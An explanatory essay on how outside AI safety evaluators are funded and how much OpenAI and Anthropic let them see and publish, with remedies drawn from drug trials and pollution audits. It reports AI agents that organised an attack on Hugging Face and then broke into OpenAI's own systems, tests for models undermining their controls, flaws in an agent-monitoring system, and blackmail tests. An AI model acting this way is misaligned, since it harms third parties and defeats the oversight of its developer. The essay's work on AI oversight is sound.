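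Outside researchers can be financially independent of AI companies and still depend on them for access to models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models. METR lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the developer, and the other three covered the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. Donations funded METR's staff for all 15, but it has tested the leading American models with their developers' cooperation.

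### Foundations and funds with ties to AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation has the clearest financial interest of any large funder in the field. If one of its grantees found a serious flaw in OpenAI's models, the Foundation's stake in the company could lose value. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the Foundation's AI resilience team, according to Manifund. These ties leave the Foundation poorly placed to judge research on OpenAI neutrally, but it can also act on that research in a way other funders can't. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report on OpenAI's restructuring, describes safety and security decisions as the one narrow area where the nonprofit kept total control.

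The AI Safety Fund mixes company and charitable money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with several philanthropies and Jaan Tallinn, and it has had over $10 million in total. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, managed the fund until the institute announced in 2025 that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, then took over. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that received more than $5 million in total. Three of the recipients, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty, now also evaluate OpenAI or Anthropic. Some evaluators have therefore taken money from companies they assess, although grants of around half a million dollars probably don't decide whether these organisations survive.

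OpenAI provided about a fifth (£5.6 million) of the £27 million in the Alignment Project, a research programme led by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute is a public body, and the programme could continue on a smaller scale without OpenAI's money. But the British government wants the AI industry to help the economy grow, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with its companies.

Coefficient Giving's default policy is to donate its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which removes most of its financial interest in those companies' success. The shares could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, according to Manifund. Coefficient still has a weak interest because the foundation may need less money from it if the shares do well.

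The policy doesn't cover donors' older investments. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and also named Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which has since become Macroscopic. These four investors are behind four of the main safety funders in 2026: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic. Some of them may have since sold their shares or given them away. Alexander Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. A list of each large donor's current AI holdings would be better evidence than Berger's statement.

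Astralis Foundation has the strictest rule, refusing money from governments, major AI companies and their employees. It also pools gifts from well over a dozen donors so that none of them dominates. The rule shuts out a large potential source of funding, the gifts that other groups hope to get from AI company staff. It doesn't mention investors, so somebody who made a fortune from AI shares could apparently still donate.

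A funder, whether a company or a philanthropist, can influence what researchers publish even when no contract restricts publication, because researchers who hope for another grant have a reason not to embarrass the funder. But even researchers whose funder has no such influence need a developer's permission to study its unreleased models.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic said it would bring in outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access" too. The terms that followed differ a lot between the companies and between evaluators at the same company.

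| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
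| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, plus approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many records of past runs | Results on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have Anthropic hardware and office space. METR can publicly challenge a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information, which gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

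OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

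The confirmation rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, but it works badly when an employee wants to report a problem that managers would rather hide. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on the approved list. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that nobody has yet set standards for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

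*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, by Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The limit on publication matters because one of the models behind the Hugging Face hack was internal. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

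The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire, the start-up that sells interpretability tools. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was smaller than METR had proposed. Goodfire's role resembles contract work more than an inspection. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them.

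OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, which is among the seven principles it issued in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable for a weakness that an attacker could use, but much less so for a finding that the company's safety claims were wrong. In the same document, OpenAI asked assessors to check whether teams had followed the conditions in its safety cases, which are structured arguments that an activity is safe enough. Mowshowitz points out that none of the first four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

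Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concluded that a company with so much control over an investigation can't call it independent. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The criticism describes the terms fairly, and OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. But assessors working under such terms do sometimes publish unfavourable findings. METR and Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and METR published a report on them in October. METR's November review of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic led to calls for new regulation. Outsiders can't know how many other findings stayed private, or which assessments a company declined to allow.

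### What the Hugging Face investigation depended on

After the hack, OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood into its offices to study how its agents had behaved. Donors fund both groups. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million the previous November, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Berger told Smith that this infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

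Donations also meant that METR could refuse payment from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) disclose in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that it did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They needed the models because they had more than a thousand very long records to review and had to rely on AI for much of the reading. If each of the three had cost $50,000 for the month between their first visit and publication, their time would have cost $150,000 in total, which is probably less than OpenAI's contribution was worth, at least at the prices its customers pay.

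More money would not have removed the other limits on the outside investigation. OpenAI chose the dates it would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thought the break-in was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging the incident's severity. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months in less depth, and the outside researchers didn't check it.

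The researchers could read the records only in OpenAI's offices. The company first offered them two days, then invited them back twice when they raised questions about the data, for six days in total. Cotra said the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had allowed only two days, the team would have known less, and the public might not have realised what was missing.

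OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They state at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, which is easier because OpenAI wasn't paying them and they had less to lose by complaining.

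In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Few evaluators admit this so openly. A larger grant wouldn't have removed the problem, because the researchers feared losing access to companies.

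The investigation was still worth doing because it gave the public a far more detailed account of the attack than OpenAI had, including details that reflected badly on the company. OpenAI had no obligation to give anyone access, and the researchers praised it for sharing more data when they asked.

### Does a sponsor change the results?

Medicine has the best evidence on sponsorship, because thousands of trials test the same thing, whether a treatment works. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), written for Cochrane, a nonprofit network that summarises medical research, reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Industry-funded studies were 27 percent more likely than other studies to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 34 percent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other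 studies had favourable results, about 64 percent of the industry-funded ones would.

Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the gap. The industry's studies did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. But a company can run a flawless trial that compares its drug with a weak rival, or publish only the trials that went well. Similarly, an AI developer could let evaluators run a flawless test on a training run where it expects no trouble. Control over what an assessment covers is therefore at least as important as control over its wording.

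*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares big technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. Among the computer science faculty at four leading North American universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. This shows that such ties are common, and that a university conference or committee on AI may struggle to find members without them. The study didn't compare the findings of professors with and without company funding, so it can't show that the money changed anyone's results.

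Even the medical figures can't prove that a particular study is biased. Suppose that bias explains why favourable results were 1.27 times as common in industry-sponsored studies as in others, and that it only ever turned unfavourable results into favourable ones. Then 1 ÷ 1.27, or 79 percent, of the favourable industry results would have been favourable with any sponsor, and a reader who dismissed them all would be wrong about four times out of five. The true share of biased results could be lower than the remaining 21 percent, since companies may pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to think a product works.

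Another difficulty is that nobody can be sure what result a sponsor of AI safety research wants, whereas a drug company wants its drug to work. Anthropic's blackmail tests made its own model look dangerous, but publishing them may have helped its reputation for honesty. Donors who fear AI may be more pleased by an alarming result than a reassuring one, so METR's work deserves as careful a check as a company's. In one fair test, groups with different funders would agree in advance on how to score an evaluation, run it on the same downloadable model, and publish whatever they found.

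### Disclosure, pooled funds and guaranteed access

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and evaluators already use it. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will report which of its access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

A general statement of interests is less useful than a list of refused requests, because readers learn that a tie exists but not how much to discount the findings. Disclosing an interest can also make bias worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose the incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. The effect may be weaker for professional evaluators,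 who have reputations to protect. The list avoids much of the problem because it shows readers exactly what the evaluator didn't see.

Paying evaluators from a pooled fund weakens their link to any one company. The strongest evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

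AI companies still choose their own evaluators, much as the factories did. They could pay into a shared fund run by a body that assigns evaluators and sets their fees. The factory experiment changed several rules at once, so a fund might achieve less without random assignment and repeat measurements. Tests for deception are also harder to repeat than smoke measurements, and only a few organisations can do the work. The fund would need a manager that the companies don't control, which the AI Safety Fund lost when the Meridian Institute wound down.

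Even well-funded outside researchers depend on companies for access, a problem that guaranteed access would address. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments require developers of the most advanced AI to engage external evaluators. OpenAI has agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. After the hack, METR asked companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder. But Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of an AI oversight bill, told the New York Times that even reporting such incidents was still voluntary.

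A law requiring AI companies to hire an outside evaluator wouldn't achieve much if the company could still pick a friendly one and limit what the evaluator saw. The law would also have to set a minimum level of access, let someone other than the company choose the evaluator, and name a person to settle disputes over redactions within a fixed time.

Companies have reason to worry about security. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having outside researchers work on the company's premises reduces that risk, as do OpenAI's arrangements. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, notes that outsiders already examine nuclear plants and aircraft, whose makers also have secrets to protect. With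 a legal right of access, the Hugging Face investigators could have asked for a seventh day without an invitation and traced the agents' activity into OpenAI's own systems.
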